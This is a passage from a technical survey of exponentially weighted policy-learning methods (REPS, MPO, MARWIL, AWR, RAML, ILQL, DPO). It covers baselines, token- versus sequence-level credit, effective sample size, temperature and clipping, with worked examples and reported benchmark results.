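In *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (REPS), Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) objected to policy updates that discard too much of what the data contain. An update that always takes the best observed action stops exploring early, and it can avoid whole states just because the learner has tried only bad actions there. REPS limits the KL divergence between the new and old joint distributions of states and actions, so it doesn't need to take the states from μ.

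A policy can't choose its states freely, however. In the long run it must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Adding this condition to the Lagrangian gives every state its own multiplier V(s), and the weight becomes exp(δ/η), where η is the temperature and

δ = r + E[V(next state)] − V(s)

This resembles an advantage, but REPS gets V from the optimization itself, by minimizing the convex dual of the original problem over V and η together. If V is linear in state features, a standard optimizer can do this for small problems.

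REPS outperformed two kinds of policy gradient on three toy problems, averaged over 150 runs, and learned faster than SARSA, a value-learning method, on a task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. In simulated table tennis, it learned to choose between strokes, with a reward of 1 for each successful hit. From a starting success rate of about 24%, it could stall at about 39%, but with better starting policies it reached up to 59%. Peters and colleagues also noticed that REPS and reward-weighted regression had nearly the same update for whole episodes, and wrote that the relation between them was not yet fully understood. For a single choice the two coincide, because EM with the transformed reward exp(r/β) has the same target as the KL constraint.

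Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, brought the idea to deep networks. Their method, MPO, limits only the divergence between choices within each state and takes the states from stored experience. A separate network Q predicts the return that follows each action, and the improved policy is

q(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η)

Since Q can score untried actions, MPO samples several new actions from the current policy in each stored state and compares them without further trials in the environment. It finds the temperature η by minimizing ηε + η · E_s[log E_{a∼π_k} exp(Q/η)]. The slope of this function is ε minus the average KL divergence between q and π_k, so at the minimum the average divergence equals the limit ε.

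The supervised step then fits a network to q, with a further KL limit between the old and new networks. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that this limit greatly increased stability. They also say the direction of the fit makes the policy less likely to lose its randomness too soon. In one suite of simulated control tasks, MPO needed on average fewer than 1,000 attempts to reach its best performance. On a parkour course for a two-legged walker, it took about 70,000 attempts to match what PPO reached in about a million. Its results were less impressive on five Atari games with the same KL settings. It tied the best baseline on Pong but scored 10,317 on Q*bert, where the best baseline scored 23,784.

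Wang and colleagues worked with fixed data from an unknown policy μ. They had millions of recordings of people playing King of Glory, a mobile battle game, but not the probability with which each player chose each action. Importance weights can't be computed without those probabilities, but the weighted likelihood can be estimated from samples of μ alone. This is equally useful for responses written by people, which also come without probabilities.

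MARWIL weights each recorded action by exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage, so a larger β puts more of the weight on high-advantage actions. "Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data", which introduced the method, shows that with exact advantages the target policy is at least as good in every state as μ, the policy that generated the data. The same guarantee holds for any rule that shifts probability toward actions with higher advantages, such as weighting by the positive part of A plus a small constant. The exponential also gives the highest expected advantage for a given limit on KL divergence from μ.

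In a driving simulator, Wang and colleagues mixed ten races by a good rule-based driver with ten races of random steering. Plain imitation scored 2,710. They compared MARWIL with a loss weighted by 1 + βA, a linear approximation of the exponential that becomes negative for bad enough actions. The linear weight scored higher at the smallest β (6,396 against 5,583) but lower at the largest (7,152 against 9,492). Both losses did best at the largest β, so these results don't show where sharper weights would begin to do harm. MARWIL also won most often in simulated soccer at every mixture of perfect and random play they tried, with three runs each. For King of Glory, they report only that the agent reached the level of an experienced player in a proprietary test that nobody else can check.

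AWR is simpler than either REPS or MPO. Peng and colleagues dropped the dual function, the Q network and the extra KL limits. Each round has three parts:

- Collect about 2,000 steps with the current policy and add them to a buffer that holds the latest 50,000.
- Fit the value function V to the returns in the buffer by ordinary regression.
- Fit the policy to the actions in the buffer with weights exp((R − V)/β), where R is the estimated return. A cap on the weights prevents very large updates.

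The buffer holds data from many past policies, so Peng and colleagues extend the derivation to a mixture of them. μ becomes this mixture, weighting each policy in a state by how often it visited that state, and the correct baseline becomes the average of the policies' values. A single regression on the whole buffer estimates that average. The KL limit then keeps the new policy near the mixture rather than the latest policy.

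*Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) traces the mathematics of advantage weighting to Neumann and Peters (2009), so AWR's contribution was mainly a simple method that worked with deep networks.

### What the baseline changes

For one prompt, subtracting the baseline does not change the target, because exp((r − V)/β) is exp(r/β) times the constant exp(−V/β), which cancels when we divide by Z. With exponential weights, the reward shifts that slowed down plain reward weighting therefore have no effect on the target either.

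The constant differs across prompts, and without a baseline it determines how much each prompt counts. One example has two prompts, an easy one on which every answer scores well and a hard one. For each prompt, μ produces a brief answer and a detailed answer equally often, and β is 1.

| Prompt | Answer | Reward | exp(r) | exp(r − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Brief | 3 | 20.1 | 0.61 |
| Easy | Detailed | 4 | 54.6 | 1.65 |
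| Hard | Brief | 2 | 7.4 | 2.72 |
| Hard | Detailed | 0 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

The baseline reduces the easy prompt's share of the total weight from 90% to 42%, although the choice of answer matters less on that prompt than on the hard one. A network that can treat the prompts separately reaches the same optimum with or without the baseline, giving 73% detailed answers on the easy prompt and 88% brief answers on the hard one.

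Now suppose the network has to use a single probability for both prompts. Without a baseline, the weights lead it to give detailed answers 67% of the time, and the average reward falls from 2.25 to 2.17. With the baseline, it gives detailed answers 38% of the time, and the average reward rises to 2.31. So the baseline matters when the network can't fit each prompt separately. It also affects the order of learning, because a prompt with tiny weights hardly changes the parameters until training on the others has nearly finished.

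Peng and colleagues derive the baseline by maximizing the improvement over μ instead of the expected return. This can't change the solution to their exact problem, since J(μ) doesn't depend on π. The baseline makes a difference only because AWR then drops the normalizer Z. Dividing each state's weights by that state's Z would cancel any baseline.

### AWR's experiments

Peng and colleagues compared AWR with other methods on six simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, most of which involve making a jointed body run or hop. The strongest of the other methods was soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a Q network from stored data and also rewards the policy for varying its actions. The table shows the average final return over five training runs with different random seeds, and includes standard deviations for AWR and SAC.

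| Task | RWR | PPO | SAC | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 1161 | 5909 ± 371 | 5067 ± 256 |
| HalfCheetah | 1400 | 4920 | 9297 ± 1206 | 9136 ± 184 |
| Hopper | 605 | 1391 | 2769 ± 552 | 3405 ± 121 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 8048 ± 700 | 4996 ± 697 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 121 | not tested | 229 ± 2 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 2617 | 5805 ± 587 | 5813 ± 483 |

AWR far outperforms reward-weighted regression (RWR) on most of these tasks. It matches SAC on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and beats it on Hopper, but SAC does better on Ant and much better on Humanoid, the most complex body. AWR also needed more data than SAC to reach these results. The comparison omits MPO because Peng and colleagues found no code that reproduced its published results and couldn't reproduce them with their own.

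The large lead over PPO is probably partly due to the PPO implementation. In separate tasks where a simulated humanoid or dog had to imitate recorded movements, the comparison used a highly tuned PPO, and the gap shrank. On a humanoid cartwheel, AWR scored 0.78 of the possible return and PPO 0.76; on a spin kick, the scores were 0.77 and 0.70. RWR almost completely failed on both, at 0.03 and 0.05, but it matched PPO on the dog's trot and turn. Leaving out AWR's additions therefore hurts performance much more on some tasks than on others.

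Peng and colleagues removed their additions one at a time to find out which mattered. Performance fell clearly when they took out the baseline or trained only on data from the latest policy. It fell less when they replaced their smoothed return estimates with plain sums of observed rewards. The baseline result fits the argument about states with different typical returns. A running robot's future return depends heavily on whether it is already running well or about to fall, so raw returns would concentrate the weights on states where it is already running well.

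They also varied the size of the buffer from 5,000 to 500,000 steps. Small buffers made training unstable, perhaps because the networks overfitted to the limited data. Large buffers made training more stable but slower, as expected from the derivation, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the buffered data, which changes slowly when the buffer is large.

The experiments closest to fine-tuning on a fixed dataset used one million recorded steps per task and no new data. Without modification, AWR matched or beat the policy that produced the data, and did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two more complicated methods designed for fixed data. PPO did badly, and plain imitation often beat TD3 and SAC, which tend to overestimate the value of actions that the data don't contain. These results are good evidence that AWR is safe to run on fixed data, but weaker evidence that it can extract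 a good policy from mediocre data, because the recordings came from policies already trained with SAC. Wang and colleagues' experiments are a harder test of that ability because they used mixtures of perfect and random play.

### When the data hold one response per prompt

The derivation assumes that the data contain several choices for the same state. If there is only one, the weights do not affect the optimum. For example, if a prompt appears once, with response b and a weight of 0.9, its loss is −0.9 log π(b), which is lowest when π(b) is 1. A weight of 0.01 would give the same optimum.

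Kozakowski and colleagues prove that when no state in AWR's buffer repeats with a different action, a policy flexible enough to fit every state separately ends up copying the buffer. They tested this in a small game whose state is a row of N bits. In each of five moves, the player flips one bit, earning 1 for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing 1 for the opposite, so the best possible score is 5. AWR's scores began to fall at N = 8, where the game has 1,280 states, and for N between 20 and 30 it struggled to flip even one bit correctly. Their own method uses a Q network to score several possible actions in each state, much as MPO does, and still did well at N = 30, where the game has about five billion states.

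States almost never repeat in continuous control, yet AWR did well on most of the Gym tasks. This is probably because real networks generalize between similar states and training stops before they fit each state exactly, so a heavily weighted action still influences the policy in neighboring states. Instruction datasets often have a single response per prompt, in which case the weights can act only indirectly, by determining which examples shape the shared parameters most. Sampling several responses to each prompt brings the data closer to what the derivation assumes.

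### Removing Z by comparing pairs

Preference optimization begins with the same closed form and turns it around. Solving the formula for the reward, with Z now computed from r instead of A, gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/μ(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it's the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a difference:

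r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = β log(π*(y⁺)/μ(y⁺)) − β log(π*(y⁻)/μ(y⁻))

In the example at β = 1, the two logarithms are 1.90 for d and −0.10 for c, and their difference is 2, which equals the difference between the rewards of 4 and 2. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, puts this difference into the logistic loss for reward models, with the trained network in place of π* and the starting model in place of μ. DPO trains the policy directly on people's choices between two responses, without a reward model, value function or exponentiated weights. It requires pairs of responses to the same prompt and the starting model's probability for each response, which AWR never uses.

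## 2016–2026: Weights for whole responses or for single tokens

A reward usually scores a finished response, but a language model generates that response one token at a time. Training can give every token in a response the same weight or weight each token separately. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) introduced RAML, an early use of exponentiated rewards on text, for speech recognition and translation. RAML samples whole outputs in proportion to their exponentiated reward, then trains on them with the ordinary loss.

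### Sampling outputs by edit distance

RAML needs a reference output y\*, such as a human translation, and its reward measures how similar another output is to that reference. The target distribution is

q(y|y\*) = exp(r(y,y\*)/β) / Z

RAML's target distribution q is the exponentially weighted target from the KL constraint, with a uniform distribution over all possible outputs in place of μ. Training minimizes −E_q[log π(y|x)], which is equivalent to minimizing KL(q‖π), with the arguments in the same order as in AWR. As β approaches zero, q puts all its probability on the reference output and RAML becomes SFT. At higher β, the model also trains on imperfect outputs, with near misses sampled more often than bad mistakes. Sampling from q doesn't involve the model, so it can run in parallel as data preparation.

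Norouzi and colleagues mostly used the negative edit distance as the reward. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Sampling then takes two steps:

- Draw a distance e with probability proportional to c(e)·exp(−e/β), where c(e) is the number of outputs at that distance.
- Draw an output at that distance from the reference.

For a reference of m tokens and a vocabulary of v, there are about m·v ways to substitute or delete one token and (m + 1)·v ways to insert one, which gives c(1) = (2m + 1)·v. For larger distances, Norouzi and colleagues add up the possible numbers of substitutions s and ignore complications such as repeated words:

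c(e) ≈ v^e · Σ_s (m choose s) · (m + e − 2s choose e − s)

They report that at a temperature of 0.6, more than 60% of 20-token targets stay intact. The formula doesn't reproduce this. With their vocabulary of 61 speech sounds, c(1) is 2,501, which would make a single edit about 470 times as likely as no edit. The experiments probably use a different temperature scale from the formula.

For other rewards, such as the translation score BLEU, there is no simple way to count the outputs at each reward level. One can still sample edited outputs from a simpler distribution and correct with importance weights, which turns RAML back into a weighted likelihood. *Token-level and sequence-level loss smoothing for RNN language models* (2018) uses this method. It also draws replacement words from a small vocabulary suited to the task, because a random word from the full vocabulary of 10,000 or more rarely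 fits.

On TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences, RAML lowered the error rate for speech sounds, averaged over four training runs, from 22.2% to 19.9%. The best temperature was 0.9, where almost every target contained errors, commonly five to nine in a sequence of 20. On English-to-French translation with 36 million sentence pairs, RAML used only substitutions and raised average BLEU from 36.50 to 36.91. This small gain is for the temperature that scored best on the test set out of five. The averages cover about 70 evaluations within one epoch, so they give little information about how much separate training runs would differ.

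These were recurrent networks trained from scratch, with a reference for every input. Fine-tuning a modern model on open-ended prompts is different because random edits to a good answer mostly produce ungrammatical or false ones. Samples from an earlier model are at least fluent, which is a good reason to use μ in the target instead of a uniform distribution.

### Implicit language Q-learning

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, treated each token as an action. Their method, ILQL, trains a critic on fixed data. The critic is a network with two kinds of output: Q(h,a), the expected return if token a follows the text h, and V(h), the value of the text before that choice. Two regressions train it together:

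- Q(h,a) moves toward the immediate reward plus 0.99 times V of the text that follows.
- V(h) moves toward an upper expectile of Q(h,a) over the tokens in the data.

An expectile is an average fitted with unequal penalties for errors above and below it. For u = Q − V, the loss is |τ − 1(u < 0)|·u², where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V is the mean of Q. At τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when Q is above V, so V ends up close to the value of the best token in the data. Because Q is fitted to later values of V, a prefix can have a high value if it has some good recorded continuations, even if most were poor. ILQL also lowers Q for tokens that the data don't contain.

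AWR would next train a policy with weights exp((Q − V)/β). ILQL instead fine-tunes a model by ordinary SFT and, during generation, adds (Q − V)/β to the model's score for each possible next token. After renormalization, this gives exactly AWR's token-level target, and one can change β without retraining.

The main test was a game in which the model asks questions about a hidden image and loses a point each turn until the dialogue identifies the image well enough. Snell and colleagues then added a two-point penalty for each question answered "yes" or "no", and a broader penalty that also covered other uninformative replies. The column "mean critic" shows the same method with τ = 0.5.

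| Reward | SFT | Filtered imitation | Mean critic | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −5.25 | −5.07 | −5.14 | −5.21 |
| Yes/no penalty | −10.85 | −7.48 | −5.91 | −5.57 |
| Broader penalty | −15.16 | −9.13 | −7.63 | −6.57 |

The recorded dialogues were already close to optimal for the original reward, so no method gained much. The critics helped when the reward differed from what the data showed, and also when labels were noisy. On a task of writing Reddit comments with penalties of 5 or 10 for toxicity, ILQL averaged 0.0, while a model trained only on comments labeled non-toxic averaged −0.74. Snell and colleagues explain that filtering keeps borderline comments that happened to get a good label, whereas a critic averages over similar comments.

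They also tried AWR with the same critic. Its best score on the yes/no task was −5.96, not far behind ILQL's −5.57, but its scores varied much more across settings, with a standard deviation of 2.82 compared with ILQL's 0.46. They suspect the weights made the gradients noisy. However, they used extreme settings, multiplying advantages by 4, 8 or 16 before exponentiating, which turns an advantage of 1 into a weight of 55, 2,981 or 8.9 million. Training might have been more stable with smaller multipliers.

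Token-level ILQL scored −5.57 and took 5 seconds per dialogue. A version that treated each utterance as one action scored −5.89 and took 22 seconds, because it had to generate and rank several utterances. CHAI, an older utterance-level method, matched ILQL's score when well tuned, so the advantages of working with tokens here are mostly speed and ease of tuning. But ILQL needs about twice the training time of SFT and a second network during generation.

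### Splitting a sequence weight into token weights

If the whole response is treated as one action, every token's log-probability gets the same weight. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* applies this approach to whole conversations. Baheti and colleagues also treat the response as one action, although one variant of their method works token by token. If each token is treated as an action, its weight depends on how much it changes the response's expected reward. The two framings are closely related, because any distribution over responses also determines a distribution over the next token.

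Let s be a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far, and let M(s) be the average exponentiated reward when μ completes it:

M(s) = E_μ[exp(r/β) | s]

Before the first token, M equals the normalizer Z. After the last token nothing is left to average, so M is exp(r/β). The target gives each full response probability μ(y)exp(r/β)/Z. Adding this up over all responses that begin with s gives the probability of the prefix:

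π\*(s) = μ(s)·M(s)/Z

The probability of the next token is the ratio of two such terms, one for the prefix with the token and one for the prefix without it:

π\*(y_t|s) = μ(y_t|s) · M(s, y_t)/M(s)

A sequence weight of exp(r/β)/Z implies a weight for each token, which is the Q/V ratio from reward-weighted regression with exp(r/β) as the reward. Each token's Q is the next token's V, so multiplying the ratios along a response cancels everything except the last Q, which is exp(r/β), and the first V, which is Z. Their ratio is the sequence weight. A token that doesn't affect the reward has a weight of 1.

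The "soft value" is β log M(s), and the token weight is exp(ΔV/β), where ΔV is the change in soft value. Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, derived the corresponding recursion for RAML. They required the token probabilities to multiply to RAML's distribution over whole outputs, and found that the solution satisfies the same equations as the best policy in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use the version with a reference model, which corresponds to μ here.

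### Mean values lead to a different target

An ordinary critic predicts the mean reward E_μ[r|s], and token-level AWR exponentiates the change in that mean. Although these weights also multiply to exp((r − V)/β) along a response, the reweighted next-token probabilities don't sum to one after every prefix. Each prefix therefore needs its own normalizer, and these normalizers change the distribution over responses. Weights based on the soft value don't need these normalizers, because the average of M(s, y_t) over the next token is M(s).

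For example, suppose a model answers a math question in two tokens. The first is "Roughly" or "Exactly", with equal probability, and the second is "5" or "6". After "Exactly", the model generates "6" 20% of the time. "Roughly 5" and "Roughly 6" both get partial credit, a reward of 1. "Exactly 6" gets a reward of 4, and "Exactly 5" gets 0. The temperature β is 1.

| Response | μ | Reward | exp(r) | Target from sequence weights | Target from mean values |
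|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Roughly 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Exactly 5 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Exactly 6 | 0.10 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Mean reward | 0.90 | | | 3.21 | 2.23 |

M is 7.22 before the first token, 2.72 after "Roughly" and 11.72 after "Exactly". The first-token weight is therefore 2.72/7.22 = 0.38 for "Roughly" and 11.72/7.22 = 1.62 for "Exactly", which makes the probability of "Exactly" 0.81. If the next token after "Exactly" is "6", its weight is 54.6/11.72 = 4.66. The product of the two token weights, 1.62 × 4.66 = 7.56, equals the sequence weight, 54.6/Z.

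However, the mean reward is 1 after "Roughly" and only 0.8 after "Exactly". The mean critic gives the two openings advantages of 0.1 and −0.1, so the probability of "Exactly" falls to 0.45. Both targets have the same second-token probabilities, with "6" following "Exactly" 93% of the time. The mean critic scores an opening by the average reward of μ's completions, even though the trained model will complete it better.

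The mean-value target also stays closer to μ, with a KL divergence of 0.57 compared with 1.24, so comparing the two at the same β is slightly unfair. Raising β to 1.5 for the sequence weights lowers their divergence to 0.56, and their mean reward is still higher, at 2.39. A second round with fresh samples would correct the mean critic, because the new model usually finishes "Exactly" well, but a critic that only averages the original data can't be corrected this way. ILQL's expectile is another possible remedy. At τ = 0.9, it would value "Exactly" at 2.77, not far from the soft value of 2.46.

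When rewards are 0 or 1, a standard critic that predicts the success rate p is enough, provided one converts its output correctly:

M(s) = 1 + p(s)·(exp(1/β) − 1)

In the earlier example, a token with probability 0.1 raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5. At β = 0.25, its correct target probability is 0.24. Exponentiating the change in the chance of success gives 0.30, so a critic that predicts only the mean reward can also move probability too far. Zhou and colleagues learn the whole distribution of rewards after each prefix, so they can change the temperature later without retraining the critic.

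The soft value assumes that the model controls every later token. In a conversation, the other speaker controls some of them, so M favors openings that occasionally get a lucky reply. Štrupl and colleagues found the same flaw in exponential weights. The mean critic is therefore better justified for conversations.

### Prefixes count differently

Treating the response as one action also avoids AWR's mismatch between the states in the data and those the new policy reaches. If we group the sequence-weighted loss by prefix, each prefix s has a total weight of μ(s)·M(s), which is proportional to its probability under the target. The token ratios M(s, y_t)/M(s) average to 1 after every prefix, so weighting by them instead counts each prefix as often as it occurs in the data.

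In the example, the choice after "Exactly" gets 81% of the second-token weight under sequence weights and 50% under the soft token ratios. A mean critic without its normalizers gives it 84%, because AWR gives more weight to states with varied rewards. These shares matter only for a network that can't fit every prefix separately, and sequence weights concentrate its training on the prefixes the target policy will actually reach.

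An accurate soft critic can reduce the variance of the gradient while keeping this emphasis. The weight exp(r/β) on token t is replaced with M(s, y_t), its average given the text up to and including that token. The expected gradient, and therefore the objective, stays the same because later tokens only add noise to the weight on token t.

### Noise from the sequence, errors from the critic

A sequence weight gives the same credit to every token in a response, whether the token belongs to a decisive step or a polite opening. With enough data, this does no harm. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents from stored attempts, analyzes how weighting whole attempts changes the frequency of any behavior within them. If Ψ measures the behavior and w is the attempt's weight, the average of Ψ changes by Cov(w,Ψ)/E[w]. A useful step therefore becomes more common without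 a reward of its own, while an irrelevant phrase, which has zero covariance with the weight, stays as common as before.

In a small sample, though, irrelevant phrases can correlate with reward by chance. Suppose five of ten responses open with "Let's see", including two of the three correct ones. Filtered imitation then trains the model to open with "Let's see" 67% of the time instead of 50%. Long responses contain more phrases that can correlate with reward this way. A good critic would give the phrase a weight near 1 because it doesn't change the expected outcome.

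An inaccurate critic introduces errors that more samples of the same kind won't average out. If the critic's soft value for "Roughly" is too high by 2, the odds of that opening rise by a factor of e² = 7.4, and its target probability goes from 19% to 63%. The overestimate also lowers the raw weights on "5" and "6" after "Roughly", since the inflated value is subtracted when computing their advantages. This would offset the error at the first token, but both weights fall by the same factor, so normalization cancels the reduction and the error remains.

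Soft values are also hard to estimate from few samples, because rare successes dominate them. The one-in-five continuation "6" contributes 10.9 of the 11.7 in M for "Exactly". Five recorded completions have a 33% chance of including no "6", in which case any critic that relies on them will rate "Roughly" higher than "Exactly". Whole-response weights also need the rare success in the data, but they don't require a network to predict it correctly at every position. So token weights make most sense when responses are long, many of them share prefixes, and a critic can learn which steps matter.

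### Tests of token-level credit

Dai and colleagues' experiments come closest to a controlled comparison, because RAML and their method, VAML, aim at the same kind of target, but RAML assigns credit per output and VAML per token. VAML first trains a critic that is given the reference output, then fits the model to the critic's token probabilities. Over nine runs on German-to-English translation, average BLEU was 27.01 for maximum likelihood, 27.74 for RAML and 28.16 for VAML. With a stronger decoder, the scores were 28.06, 28.56 and 28.84. On image captioning, the score ranges of RAML and VAML were almost identical. Dai and colleagues suspect that captions are harder for the critic because each image has several references, and they call their critic far from perfect even on translation. A reference makes the critic's predictions easier, so these gains may be larger than one would get from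 a score without a reference.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces OREO, which trains a policy and a soft value network on stored solutions with only a final reward for correctness. OREO uses the logarithmic form of the token ratio, in which β·log(π\*/π_ref) must equal the change in soft value at each token. It penalizes squared violations of this equation instead of maximizing a weighted likelihood. Different versions treat a token, a reasoning step or the whole response as the action. OREO outperformed rejection sampling and DPO on math problems and household tasks in a text game, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 52.5% on the MATH benchmark. But OREO also learns from failed solutions, which rejection sampling discards, so the comparison between the two doesn't show how much token-level credit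 helps.

On grade-school math, Zhou and colleagues got higher accuracy with soft values than earlier methods did with mean values, at a lower KL divergence from the reference model. On an artificial path-finding task, however, a mean-value method did about as well as theirs. Part of the difference on math may come from the training data, since their method collects new data during training while the earlier ones use a fixed dataset.

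Weights that involve no reward have also had large effects. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, weighting tokens by the model's own probability raised average accuracy from 15.92% to 31.58%, while weighting whole sequences the same way barely changed it. A sequence's weight is the product of hundreds of probabilities, so it is close to zero. Since exp(r/β) doesn't have this numerical problem, the result is only weak evidence about reward weights.

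A simpler approach is to decide by hand which tokens matter. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn requests into structured calls to other software in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*. Given a request in Spanish, a model may pick the right function but fill in its arguments in English, and the call fails. Only the argument tokens determine whether the language is right, so the researchers multiplied the reward on those tokens by 3. The table gives the share of test cases with the right argument language and the share with a fully correct call.

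| Method | Multiplier | Right language | Correct call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% |
| PPO | 1 | 71.1% | 45.4% |
| PPO | 3 | 50.8% | 25.9% |

The extra weight helped GRPO a little and badly destabilized PPO. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the instability to PPO's normalization of advantages across the whole batch, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. The gain for GRPO is hard to trust because another comparison in the paper lists unweighted GRPO at 81.2% and 66.9%. A more detailed reward for the whole response made a bigger difference, raising the share of responses with the right language from 61.3% to 74.0%. Plain SFT, with the checkpoint chosen on validation data, reached 79.1% and 67.4%, better than either row for GRPO. Both reinforcement-learning methods sampled from the current model, so the study doesn't test token weights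 on fixed data.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) combines the two kinds of credit by adding a separate reward for each token, multiplied by α, to GRPO's shared advantage for the whole response. The default is α = 1, but the paper recommends a smaller α, or one that grows during training, when the model that scores the reasoning steps is less reliable.

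## 2018–2025: Temperature, clipping and normalization of the weights

Exponential weights on responses or tokens are very sensitive to the scale of the scores. Raising a score by δ multiplies its weight by exp(δ/β), so doubling every score squares every weight. At β = 0.05, a score of 4.5 gives a weight of exp(90), which overflows a 32-bit float. Even much smaller weights can let one example outweigh thousands of others, so most methods cap or rescale the weights.

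### Effective sample size

Suppose a weighted average uses n independent measurements, each with variance σ². The average has variance σ²·Σw²/(Σw)², while an ordinary average of m measurements has variance σ²/m. The two are equally precise when m = (Σw)²/Σw², which is the effective sample size. As a fraction of the dataset, it is

m/n = (E[w])²/E[w²]

The fraction E[w]²/E[w²] is 1 when the weights are equal and gets smaller as they become more variable. For the four responses in the running example, the weights exp(r/β) at β = 2 are 1, 1.65, 2.72 and 7.39. Averaging under μ gives E[w] = 2.18 and E[w²] = 8.15, so the fraction is 2.18²/8.15 = 0.58. At β = 1 it is 0.21, so 1,000 weighted examples are about as informative as 213 equally weighted ones.

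| β | Weight of d relative to a | Target share of d | Mean reward | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.34 | 2.08 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 0.67 | 3.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2,981 | 0.96 | 3.90 | 0.11 |

As β grows, all the weights approach 1 and training becomes plain imitation. As β approaches zero, the model learns to copy only the best response, d, and the effective sample size, as a fraction of the dataset, approaches d's share of 0.1. The small-β limit is worse with many prompts, because nearly all the weight goes to the response with the largest advantage in the whole dataset and the other prompts have almost no effect on training.

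If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−σ²/β²) of the data. This fraction is 37% when the temperature β is one standard deviation, 2% at half a standard deviation, and about one ten-millionth at a quarter. The fraction measured in a small batch can be too high, because n examples can't have an effective sample size below one, and the batch usually lacks the extreme rewards that would dominate the average.

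Moving π\* far from μ makes the effective fraction of samples small, whatever formula produces the weights. Since π\*/μ equals w/E[w], Jensen's inequality shows that the effective fraction is at most exp(−KL(π\*‖μ)). Filtering reaches this limit exactly because it gives equal weight to every sample it keeps.

Exponential weights give the highest reward for a given KL divergence, but they aren't the best choice for a given effective sample size. Maximizing E[wr] with E[w] and E[w²] fixed leads to weights that are linear in the reward, cut off at zero. Three kinds of weight with the same effective fraction, 0.30, compare as follows in the example:

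| Weight | Mean reward of the target |
|---|---|
| r − 0.75, or 0 if that is negative | 2.88 |
| exp(r/1.25) | 2.76 |
| 1 if r ≥ 2, else 0 | 2.67 |

### Choosing the temperature

The simplest approach is to fix β in advance. Peng and colleagues use one constant for all their AWR experiments. *AWAC* (2020) keeps AWR's loss but computes advantages from a learned Q network. It uses one constant for robot manipulation and another for simulated running tasks. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) applies reward-weighted regression to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The last column of the table gives 2.3β, the rise in score that multiplies a weight by ten.

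| Method | Score in the exponent | β | Rise for a tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | Advantage | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| AWAC, manipulation | Advantage | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| AWAC, running | Advantage | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| RWR, language model | Standardized reward | 5 | 11.5 |

These temperatures are comparable only if the scores have similar spreads. Hu and colleagues' rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and mostly lie between −2.5 and 2.5, so most weights lie between 0.61 and 1.65. If the rewards were normally distributed, the effective fraction would be 0.96. The fine-tuning was therefore almost unweighted, and its dataset included responses from the pairwise comparisons used to train the reward model. GPT-4 rated the model 5.62 on average, compared with 6.45 for the SFT baseline. A likely reason is that training imitated the poor responses nearly as strongly as the good ones. The result is thus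 little evidence against sharper weights.

Relative entropy policy search and maximum a posteriori policy optimization solve for β from a KL limit instead. In the example, a limit of 0.5 gives β = 1.48. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would change the solution to 14.8 and leave the target the same, whereas a fixed β of 1.48 would then put almost all the weight on d. Solving for β requires an average of exp(A/β) over many possible choices in the same state. *AWAC* uses a constant for the related reason that adapting β would require access to the policy that produced the data. With a language model, one can estimate the average by sampling several responses per prompt. Peng and colleagues could also have adapted β, but found that a constant worked well.

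Tuning β requires training several models and comparing them on held-out prompts. Repeating a mild step takes less compute and can also reach a sharp target. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that N exact rounds at β, each starting from the previous round's policy, have the same optimum as one round at β/N. In the example, two rounds at β = 2 therefore reach the β = 1 target. Their effective fractions are 0.58 and 0.66, compared with 0.21 for a single round at β = 1, but the second round needs fresh samples.

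### Clipping

AWR replaces each weight with min(w, w_max), because occasional huge weights made the gradients explode. This is the same as capping the exponent at log w_max. In the example at β = 1, a cap of 20 limits the exponent to 3.0, so response d gets a weight of 20 instead of 54.6. Its share of the target falls from 0.67 to 0.43, the mean reward falls from 3.14 to 2.51, and the effective fraction rises from 0.21 to 0.41.

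Raising β to 1.45 without a cap would have almost the same effect, with a mean reward of 2.52 and an effective fraction of 0.38. However, a higher β would still give excellent responses more weight than good ones, while a cap gives every response above the limit the same weight.

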